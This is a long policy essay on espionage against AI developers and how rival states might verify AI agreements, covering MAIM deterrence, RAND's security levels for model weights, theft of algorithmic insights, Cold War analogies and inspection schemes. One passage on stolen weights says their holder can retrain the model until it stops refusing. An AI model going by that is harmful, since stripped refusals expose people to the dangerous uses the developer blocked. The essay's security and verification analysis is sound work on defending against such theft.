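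Scher and colleagues would also protect insiders. Anyone who reported a violation in good faith, to the international body or directly to another government, could claim asylum with their family and get help to travel safely. A foreign government could then lawfully receive information it would otherwise need to recruit an agent to get. Scher and colleagues also consider paying insiders who report violations, but note that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

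The draft is less clear about theft. The international body could ask for saved copies of any model trained in a monitored run, and Article X would require it to share all its information with both governments, but Article XIII bars states from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not explain how to reconcile these rules. A leak would do less damage under this treaty than in a race, since the models would be fairly small and a thief could not lawfully use a stolen technique to train a large one. The technique would still be valuable to a state planning to break the treaty.

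### Why the law might tolerate spying

Some scholars explain the tolerance of espionage by its usefulness to states, which Christopher Baker calls "a functional approach" in *Tolerance of International Espionage* (2003). Kapp uses similar reasoning in *Spying for Peace* (2007), a University of Chicago master's thesis, to explain why states have never agreed to regulate peacetime spying. He argues partly that nobody could enforce a ban, and that a state which obeyed it alone could suffer terribly. But he also argues that states see some benefit in being spied on, because a rival that can verify their peaceful intentions is less likely to do something rash.

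The treaties provide better evidence. Scher and colleagues note that the main American–Soviet arms control treaties, from the first agreement on strategic weapons in 1972 to START I in 1991, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. According to Michigan Law, University of Michigan professor Steven Ratner observes that international law explicitly allows some kinds of spying, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and does not ban routine espionage.

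Terry (2020) disagrees. He thinks one should ask whether a particular operation broke a particular rule, rather than whether espionage as such is lawful. He finds that peacetime espionage is usually clearly unlawful, whether a state uses traditional methods or computers. If he is right, Article X has a further problem, because it allows only verification consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". The governments could perhaps solve this by consenting to certain intrusions in the treaty, but they would have to specify which ones.

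Even on the tolerant view, the functional argument covers only some of what a spy does inside an AI laboratory. Kapp writes of tolerating "relatively benign" spying. Lubin, a legal scholar who defends a state's liberty to spy, recognises two legitimate purposes: protecting national security and increasing stability and cooperation between states. Reading training logs to check compliance with a cap fits the second purpose well, but copying the model does not. A government that copied a model would no doubt appeal to national security instead.

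### Arnold's objections

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can observe each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he welcomes the proposal as a starting point but warns of false alarms and missed threats. If Washington mistook a Chinese cloud computing programme for a bid for superintelligence, it might attack for no reason. If it missed a powerful new design for AI models, China could reach superintelligence first.

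Governments may make errors because they watch the wrong things. Chips, data centres and total computation are fairly easy to track, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. He cites the surprise that the Chinese company DeepSeek caused in January 2025 with a cheap but capable model. Spies might also fail to find a breakthrough in time if it took only days. A government that knew this would be tempted to attack early, and its rival could foresee the attack and strike first.

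There are also too many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, with more in Europe. He expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to penetrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. If he is right, an arrangement that tolerated espionage equally on both sides would let China monitor and steal more than the United States could.

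Arnold's last objection is that the spying itself could cause a crisis. Botched spy missions nearly did so during the Cold War, and rivals racing for superintelligence would defend their secrets fiercely and spread false information about their progress. He also sees "a fine line" between spying on a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to reach superintelligence first.

This danger grows if Arnold is right about algorithms. A spy can count chips without taking much of value, but to judge whether a new training method is a breakthrough, the spy must understand it, and by then has more or less stolen it. The better monitoring he recommends would therefore bring more theft.

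### How far the reply answers the theft objection

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they say these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Intelligence services need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects, since that is their job. On their account, MAIM adds measures to make the situation less dangerous, such as agreed levels of escalation, talks about which activities would provoke sabotage, and eventually verification. They also say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

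This is a reasonable answer to Arnold's worries about false alarms and surprise, though it leaves the problems of detection unsolved. Their summary of his argument does not mention theft, but their general point partly covers it, because if China would steal American models with or without MAIM, the theft is no reason to reject MAIM. In the game, c would then equal c′.

But accepting espionage as verification means more than admitting that it happens. A promise to leave laboratories open to spying, which goes further than anything Hendrycks and Khoja explicitly ask for, would let rivals steal more. American policy was already moving towards tighter security, which the government proposed in its July 2025 plan. If Washington held back on security for the sake of an understanding with Beijing, the understanding would be responsible for some of the resulting theft. Washington could end that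 theft by leaving the understanding and securing its laboratories. Then c would be greater than c′, and theft would give Washington a reason to leave.

A passing remark by Hendrycks and Khoja suggests a bolder answer. They write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or "stealing their best models". On this reasoning, the hope of theft helps keep such a country from attacking. The remark fits awkwardly with the original proposal, which classes the theft of weights as a form of sabotage. In making it, they also concede Arnold's point that the watchers will steal. To persuade the leading state, they would have to show that the risk of war is high enough to justify letting rivals take its best models.

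## The view that espionage on AI developers should be shut out

A developer that finds a foreign hacker on its network cannot tell whether he came to read the training logs or to copy the model. Many people who work on AI security would therefore keep out every foreign intelligence service, including one that only wanted to check compliance with an agreement. One of them is Arnold, who doubted that rivals could watch each other well enough for MAIM. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Arnold compares the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities and wants the government to treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets.

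### What a thief gets

RAND, an American research organisation, sets out the basic case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, the thief would need only chips and the model's architecture, which is easier to steal than the weights and may be possible to work out from them.

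The thief also escapes the owner's controls. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them, but it can do neither when the model runs in someone else's data centre. The company may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

A stolen model may not stay with the state that stole it. That state has to protect its copy from criminals and other governments, and its security may be worse than the original owner's. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. This part of the argument applies whichever side one is on, since a model that helps terrorists build a weapon endangers the thief too.

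Theft also leaves the leader less time to test its models. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. If theft cut the lead to three months, the same tests would put it three months behind. The loss might be worse under a restraint agreement, because the leader has already given up part of its lead by slowing down.

The argument about lead time assumes that the leader would use its lead to be cautious, but the leader could equally use it to get further ahead. The argument is also unlikely to appeal to the laggard, which would have to stay behind so that the leader could be careful.

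### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They include guessing passwords, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and storming the building. A $180 cable can give an attacker full control of the device it is plugged into. RAND then sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level to match each.

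| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Level that should stop it | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login; basic encryption |
| Professional opportunist (OC2) | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| Criminal syndicate or insider (OC3) | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | SL3 | Few people with access, through restricted software; insider-threat programme |
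| Leading cyber power, standard operation (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage; limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers of defence |
| Leading cyber power, top-priority operation (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most for espionage because the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Suppose twenty of these target one developer, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

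At SL5, a developer keeps its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and guards routinely inspect devices. The developer verifies key hardware mathematically and buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, or makes its own. Its computers add noise and delays, and take the same time to produce every answer, so that an eavesdropper learns nothing from their timing or electrical signals. Nobody can recover a lost encryption key, because an attacker could use the same recovery method. Executives may need bodyguards. If the system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the company is losing money.

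A limit on how fast data can leave a site shows why this is easier for a laboratory than for a business. If the room that holds the 800-gigabyte model described earlier can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using the whole connection would need about 93 days to copy the weights. At roughly four bytes a token, that connection could still carry answers to about a thousand people at 25 tokens a second each. To serve a million people at once, the developer would need 100 megabytes a second, and a thief could then copy the model in a little over two hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them useless and ruinous. Both groups could be right about different kinds of site.

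The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

Since then, several groups have tried to make Security Level 5 possible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, calls for a national programme to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, which they intend to keep updating and to design around developers'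 productivity. Existing rules have considerable gaps. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals.

### Ideas are harder to lock up than weights

A developer could reach SL5 for its weights, and spies could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. A two-page description of a new training method is perhaps 5 kilobytes, which would pass through that 100-kilobyte-per-second connection in a twentieth of a second.

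*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this problem. It draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, and lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Six of these are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation and approaching former employees. The experts worried most about human sources. They thought that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and talkative ex-employees, because success depends more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

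Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight has to be used in a training run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At that rate, a developer with a third as many chips as the leader and algorithms a year behind would have about a ninth of the leader's effective computing power. Stealing a year of insights would raise that to a third.

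Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, code words and monitoring of what passes between compartments. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, staff face strict rules on foreign travel, and the developer plants false information to identify leakers. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments or work on protected insights from home, and researchers may have to live on site.

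This would be a strange way to do research, which often combines ideas from different teams. Experts who favoured the strictest measures and those who stressed the burden of them generally agreed that the threat was real and that the measures would be very burdensome. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified that burden. Most experts with a background in intelligence considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were.

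### How secure the leading laboratories are

No leading American laboratory appears to be close to SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not a determined state. Lisa Thiergart, who led the work on the SL5 standard, gave a slightly lower estimate in her talk *Security*. She thought most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates, since companies do not publish their levels.

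The newsletter article also lists several security lapses. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model through a badly configured website system, and then exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release. None of these is a known theft of weights, but they were simple failures, and a company that makes them is unlikely to withstand a year-long attack by 100 professionals.

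Anthropic has adopted some measures from SL4, including a limit on outgoing data, although it enforces the limit in its network rather than in hardware. Anthropic (2026) also proposes rules under which the theft of a powerful model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic admits that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, including preventing the theft of its models.

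Arnold describes a worse situation, based on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that interviewed people inside the laboratories. Gladstone described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, Chinese components that might contain back doors, and a way for hackers to work out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware used. Arnold writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights. He may be right, but he offers no public evidence of a particular theft of weights by China. He has stronger evidence of China's general effort to steal technology. The FBI's former director said that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, and prosecutors have charged a Chinese national with stealing AI technology from Google.

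Attackers are also improving. Fortune (2026) reports researchers' concern that AI now automates much of the work of finding and combining software flaws, which lets people with little skill attack thousands of systems at once. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between a flaw's discovery and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a laboratory that doesn't change its defences can drop from SL3 to SL2. Defences strong enough to stop criminals using good AI may also keep out many of the spies that MAIM relies on.

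### What Soviet spies gained

Guive Assadi studied Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project for lessons about AI and concluded that spying would probably make an AI race more dangerous. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's workers spied for Moscow, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured Soviet officials, who expected to be shot if the test failed, that the design was not an American trick.

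Historians disagree about how much time this saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway puts it at two to three years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin notes that Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, and he wonders whether the intelligence saved any time, though he accepts that it spared them a good deal of uncertainty. Assadi leans towards Holloway, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

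Assadi thinks even a small gain could have mattered a lot. Stalin at first refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. Assadi suggests that without the spies, the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This is possible, but Stalin had other reasons to change his mind, including the communist victory in China in 1949.

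The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the Soviets would have found a simple uranium bomb slow and expensive to make with the poor ore they had left. The stolen plutonium design offered them a way round the shortage. The situation in AI is fairly similar, since the United States now restricts China's access to advanced chips, and stolen insights could help Chinese laboratories do more with the chips they have.

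Assadi connects the 1940s to AI through *Racing to the Precipice*, whose model predicts that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. The danger is greatest when the leader is also only slightly ahead and enmity is high, so that each team would hate to see another win. Spying makes rivals better informed and narrows the lead, and Assadi expects it to increase enmity too. His example is Alan Nunn May, a British physicist whose exposure as a Soviet spy in 1946 may have made governments less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control.

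The claim about enmity is the weakest part of this argument. Governments assume that others are spying on them, and even allies do it. If two states each believe superintelligence will let the other rule the world, a hacking scandal would probably add little to their enmity, though the discovery of an unsuspected agent in a sensitive post could still wreck a negotiation. A narrow lead is also not always bad. Assadi cites a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a competitor that is far behind abandons safety because it has no other hope of winning, and theft could make it less desperate. He thinks the extra enmity outweighs this benefit, but that is his judgment and not a result of either model.

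He also expects spying to matter less if progress comes mainly from more chips and data, because there would be fewer short, valuable ideas to steal. And a spy cannot easily copy an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying.

### The same view in Beijing

Chinese officials make similar complaints about the United States. In September 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of using 41 hacking tools against Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. In December 2024, China's national cyber emergency team said it suspected an American intelligence agency of stealing trade secrets from an institute that designs advanced materials and from a large energy and information technology company. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the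 NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the agency first got into the phones of the center's staff through a flaw in a foreign smartphone brand's messaging service.

None of these targets was an AI laboratory. The nearest case is DeepSeek, which restricted new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media quoted a security company that had traced password-cracking attempts to American internet addresses. That is weak evidence of who was responsible, because attackers often work through computers in other countries. Flooding a service or breaking into user accounts is also not the same as stealing research.

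The US government has not admitted to any of these operations, and outsiders cannot confirm the details, but the general charge is plausible. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and the government's 2025 plan openly calls for intelligence on foreign AI projects.

China has also tightened its laws. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including some for speech recognition and personalised recommendations. Since July 2023, its Counter-Espionage Law has covered the theft of state secrets and of any other documents or data that bear on national security and interests. It also treats cyberattacks on government bodies and critical information infrastructure as espionage. A revised secrecy law, in force since May 2024, requires people who handle state secrets to get approval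 before going abroad, and restricts them for a period after they leave their posts. In February 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place strict rules on foreign travel at the fourth of their five levels, so Beijing may already be ahead of American companies on travel. But China's laws protect broad categories of information and do not specify how a company should guard its weights. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights anyway, so they mainly need to protect people, data and unreleased work.

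### What a sealed laboratory hides

A developer that shuts out thieves also shuts out anyone who might have reported that it was keeping its promises. In the repeated game, even a deal without theft holds only if the chance of catching a cheat is at least one in four. If both states' laboratories were impenetrable and neither state had another source of evidence, that chance would be close to zero and the deal would fail. A rival might also assume the worst about a laboratory behind eight layers of defence, as American officials did about Saddam Hussein's palaces.

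Secrecy also undermines the argument about lead time. A leader can use its lead to be more cautious only if it knows it is ahead. If it doesn't know how advanced its rivals are, it may assume they have caught up and cut its safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests instead that secrecy can make a race safer, but someone who relies on that result cannot also expect the leader to slow down because it knows it is far ahead.

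Assadi also warns that secrecy can prevent outside researchers from noticing that an AI system has gone wrong. Governments that impose secrecy tend to expand it and rarely give it up. Manhattan Project officials worked hard to keep the budget secret from Congress while Soviet agents copied the bomb. An AI company might similarly use its security rules to avoid awkward questions about safety.

Partial security could be worse for an agreement than either extreme, because it could prevent much of the monitoring without preventing the most damaging theft. A laboratory at SL4 would stop most of the routine operations a state might use to monitor its rival. It would not reliably stop the few top-priority operations, and a state that can mount only a handful of these may well use them to steal the best model.

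Defenders of strong security can reply that a state needs to hide its methods but not everything it has achieved. The Americans could have announced that they were building a bomb without explaining how. An AI developer could likewise disclose how much computation it used, or how its models scored on dangerous skills, while keeping its weights and techniques secret. Good security might even make the disclosures more credible. A developer that keeps all its weights in a few places, records every use of them and protects the records in hardware has better evidence to show an inspector than one with copies on employees' laptops. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) covers part of this problem by examining how outside evaluators can study a model whose weights stay private.

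The reply works only if a rival believes what it is shown. Evaluators chosen by a company may satisfy its customers, but Beijing would hardly trust an American firm's account of an American model. Chinese inspectors would need access that an SL5 laboratory is built to block, unless its designers had planned for inspectors from the start.

The view also assumes that security and inspection will come at the same time. The United States can begin to secure its laboratories on its own, but it needs China's agreement for mutual inspection. If the laboratories were secured first, several years could pass in which spies saw less and inspectors had not yet been admitted.

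## The view that agreed inspection should replace espionage

Under agreed inspection, a state checks a rival's AI development by rules both accept. People who favour it also want to keep model weights and research away from thieves, so they agree with much of the case for strong security. But they want the developer to set up a way to show outsiders that it is keeping its promises. A rival government would then have less reason to hack the developer, and less of an excuse if it were caught.

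### What consent makes possible

Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, give the most detailed defence of this view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think unilateral methods such as satellite imagery and spying can show the broad shape of a rival's activities, including its investments in chips and power. But they expect such methods to be of little use for checking compliance with rules about computations, because one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another state's computers are doing.

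In cooperative verification, the inspected state tries to prove that it is complying. It can supply records, let the other side install instruments, and explain readings that look suspicious. A spy has to work out whether the state is complying from whatever he manages to copy, and a compliant state has no chance to correct his mistakes.

The inspected state can also limit what the other side sees and check that the limit held, whereas hackers cannot demonstrate that their access is limited. The state can take an instrument apart before anyone installs it and measure how much data leaves the building afterwards.

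Harack and colleagues deliberately assume conditions that make verification difficult. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of computation can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

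### One training run, from declaration to verdict

One proposed scheme combines narrow-purpose devices installed in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that can run tests without revealing what it tests. Baker and colleagues describe a similar system in a 2025 working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews but had not been formally peer reviewed. They call the six methods listed at the start "layers" because each one, if complete, would handle all of the verification by itself, so a state that used several would have backups.

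| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Designs that hackers can break; suppliers the other side distrusts |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Both sides must vet the devices |
| Analogue sensors | Readings, such as power use, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
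| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Few or loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between what different staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without consent | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

To see how the devices would work together, suppose the United States and China cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese developer uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the 400-billion-weight model described earlier and wants to show that it complied.

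The developer declares its large clusters of chips and what it used them for. A full declaration covers the weights, data and code, along with intermediate results from the run. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a design in which the developer keeps this evidence instead of giving it to the Americans, but commits to it in advance. One way to commit is to hand over a digital fingerprint, a short value computed from the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but if the developer later alters the data, the fingerprint will no longer match.

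Network taps log some of the traffic between servers, and meters record how much power the chips draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster, which would make it hard for the developer to later give a false account of what the cluster did.

After the run, the American inspectors choose parts of it at random, and the developer must enter the evidence for those parts into what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. This is a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they know that nobody has rigged them. The developer controls the room around them, so it can enter a great deal of information while letting very little out. It supervises the operators, searches them for storage devices as they leave, and blocks stray wires and radio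 signals, perhaps with a large metal cage.

The trusted cluster repeats the chosen parts of the training run and checks that they produce roughly the results the developer declared. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the developer faked a tenth of them. Inspectors who check 30 at random have a 96 per cent chance of choosing at least one fake. Repeating 30 segments takes 0.3 per cent of the original computation, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do it in about three days.

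The inspectors also compare the declared work with the power readings. If the chips used more power or time than the declared run needed, they may also have been doing other work. Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting.

If the agreement also limits dangerous skills, the trusted cluster can test the finished model. The inspectors may want to hide the questions so that the developer cannot prepare for them. The developer can still confirm in advance that the testing program will release only the word "pass" or "fail" and will not let the inspectors read individual weights. Each answer carries one bit, and the model's 800 gigabytes of weights contain 6.4 trillion bits, so the inspectors could not extract the weights this way. They might still learn something valuable from one bit, for example whether the developer had used a technique the inspectors already suspected.

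### Where the devices could fail

A network tap could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, openly published design, scan every device, and dismantle a random sample. The developer would also limit what the devices can transmit. The inspectors, in turn, would worry that the developer will tamper with the devices, so they would want sealed enclosures that reveal any tampering. Baker and colleagues think all this would be challenging.

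A developer might also fabricate a training record to account for chips it secretly used for something else. Repeating parts of the run does not always expose the fraud, because a skilled cheat can design data and code that pass the check. Researchers still need to develop tests that detect such fakes.

A developer that cheats could also blame a mismatch in an inspector's results on innocent differences, because AI chips do many imprecise calculations in parallel and the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that modern software for running finished models gives identical answers, down to the last bit, if the inspector knows the relevant settings. This would make it much easier to check what a developer does with a finished model, though checking training is a separate problem.

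Small measurement errors matter more at large sites. The 100-megawatt site described earlier can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can account for its work only to within 5 per cent, its operator could hide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be tolerable under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but a serious violation of the 10²⁴ limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

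Chips that recorded their own activities would leave less room for error. They could use Confidential Computing, a security feature that lets a chip run an approved program on private data without exposing the data. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in hardware after selling it, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that Nvidia's current version of Confidential Computing suits limited checks on a single chip better than checks on a whole frontier training run.

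MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that shows some of the practical difficulties, a confidential test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite involving the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The participants could not inspect all the code, because running the model entirely on public software would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and checked the report meant to show that the right program had run. A rival government would be unlikely to accept this arrangement, though the institute did. The pilot's report puts the extra computation at under 5 per cent, based on Nvidia's measurements, and says most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

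Governments could start with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart also think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The processor would sit beside an AI chip in an enclosure that might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. *A System Overview* likewise aims for equipment that existing data centres could install quickly. Baker and colleagues caution that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around both the chip features and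 the external devices.

### A whistleblower and a recruited agent

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Suppose an engineer learns that her laboratory is training a model at an undeclared site. Under an agreed programme, she could privately tell the verifying body where the site is, when the run began and roughly how many chips it uses, without having to copy any code. The inspectors could then ask to visit.

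If she worked for a foreign intelligence service, she could report the same violation. But her handler might then ask how the new model works, and whether she could bring out a file. She could find it hard to refuse, since the service could expose her. The foreign government might also keep her report secret to protect her, so it would know about the violation but couldn't discuss it with the other side.

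An engineer's own government has accepted the programme, so its scope is agreed. China would presumably have to exempt reports made under it from its Counter-Espionage Law, and the United States would need similar exemptions from its secrecy laws. Even then, the engineer might doubt that a government willing to break the agreement would respect her protection under it. Foreign intelligence services could also use the programme to find disaffected staff to recruit.

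A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 64 per cent. With ten people, it is only 18 per cent. A hidden data centre with thousands of chips probably needs a fairly large staff, but Baker and colleagues doubt that methods relying on personnel would catch a small group running a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews in general, and expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims. Neither view has been tested in an international agreement on AI.

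### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have offered reassurance, but also opportunities to spy. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the ban they signed later that year left out underground tests.

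Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects a similar dispute over AI. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last. A state that thought it could turn a lead into permanent dominance would have little reason to join.

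He thinks the fear of spying can reinforce itself even when both states want a deal. If one state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, it restricts their access, which leaves its rival unsure whether that state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use this doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

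Better AI can make inspection a greater risk to the inspected state's secrets. A series of reports on chip use, each harmless by itself, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. The state also has to consider what better systems could infer from the same data in a few years. So it may offer less access as its rival's analysis improves, even though better analysis also helps detect more violations.

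Daley's main remedy is filterability, which means designing the inspection so that the evidence of compliance comes separately from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by the inspectors to ignore other secrets would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that comes close to filterability for data centres that are supposed only to run finished models. Engineers would link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the model's answers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors would have to see the cables and monitor the chips, but would not need to see the code.

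Filterability is harder for a training run because the evidence of compliance comes from the process the developer wants to keep secret. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he warns that these results do not show that a whole inspection system would resist a hostile state. Inspection rules also cannot stop intelligence analysts from combining the results with what they know from other sources.

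Technical progress would not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but people disagreed about how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. Daley wants both sides to test AI monitoring methods together before they commit to negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did similar work on seismic monitoring for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing.

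The cycle Daley describes is not inevitable. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the United States settled for narrower inspections and tolerated the remaining risk. Governments may find that harder with AI if they think one hidden project could decide the competition.

### What inspectors would not find

All the devices described so far sit in places that inspectors know about. A state could keep every declared data centre within the rules and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centres may be hard to find, so they propose tracking AI chips from the factory instead. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips until their owners destroy them. Someone would still have to find the chip factories and any clusters built before the tracking began.

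Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. American satellite photographs then showed two suspected waste sites, which North Korea refused to let the agency inspect. In September 2009, Iran declared an underground enrichment plant at Fordow that American, British and French intelligence had already discovered. The agency has also had to wait for governments to share what they know. The United States told it about a suspected Syrian reactor in April 2008, seven months after Israeli aircraft had destroyed the building.

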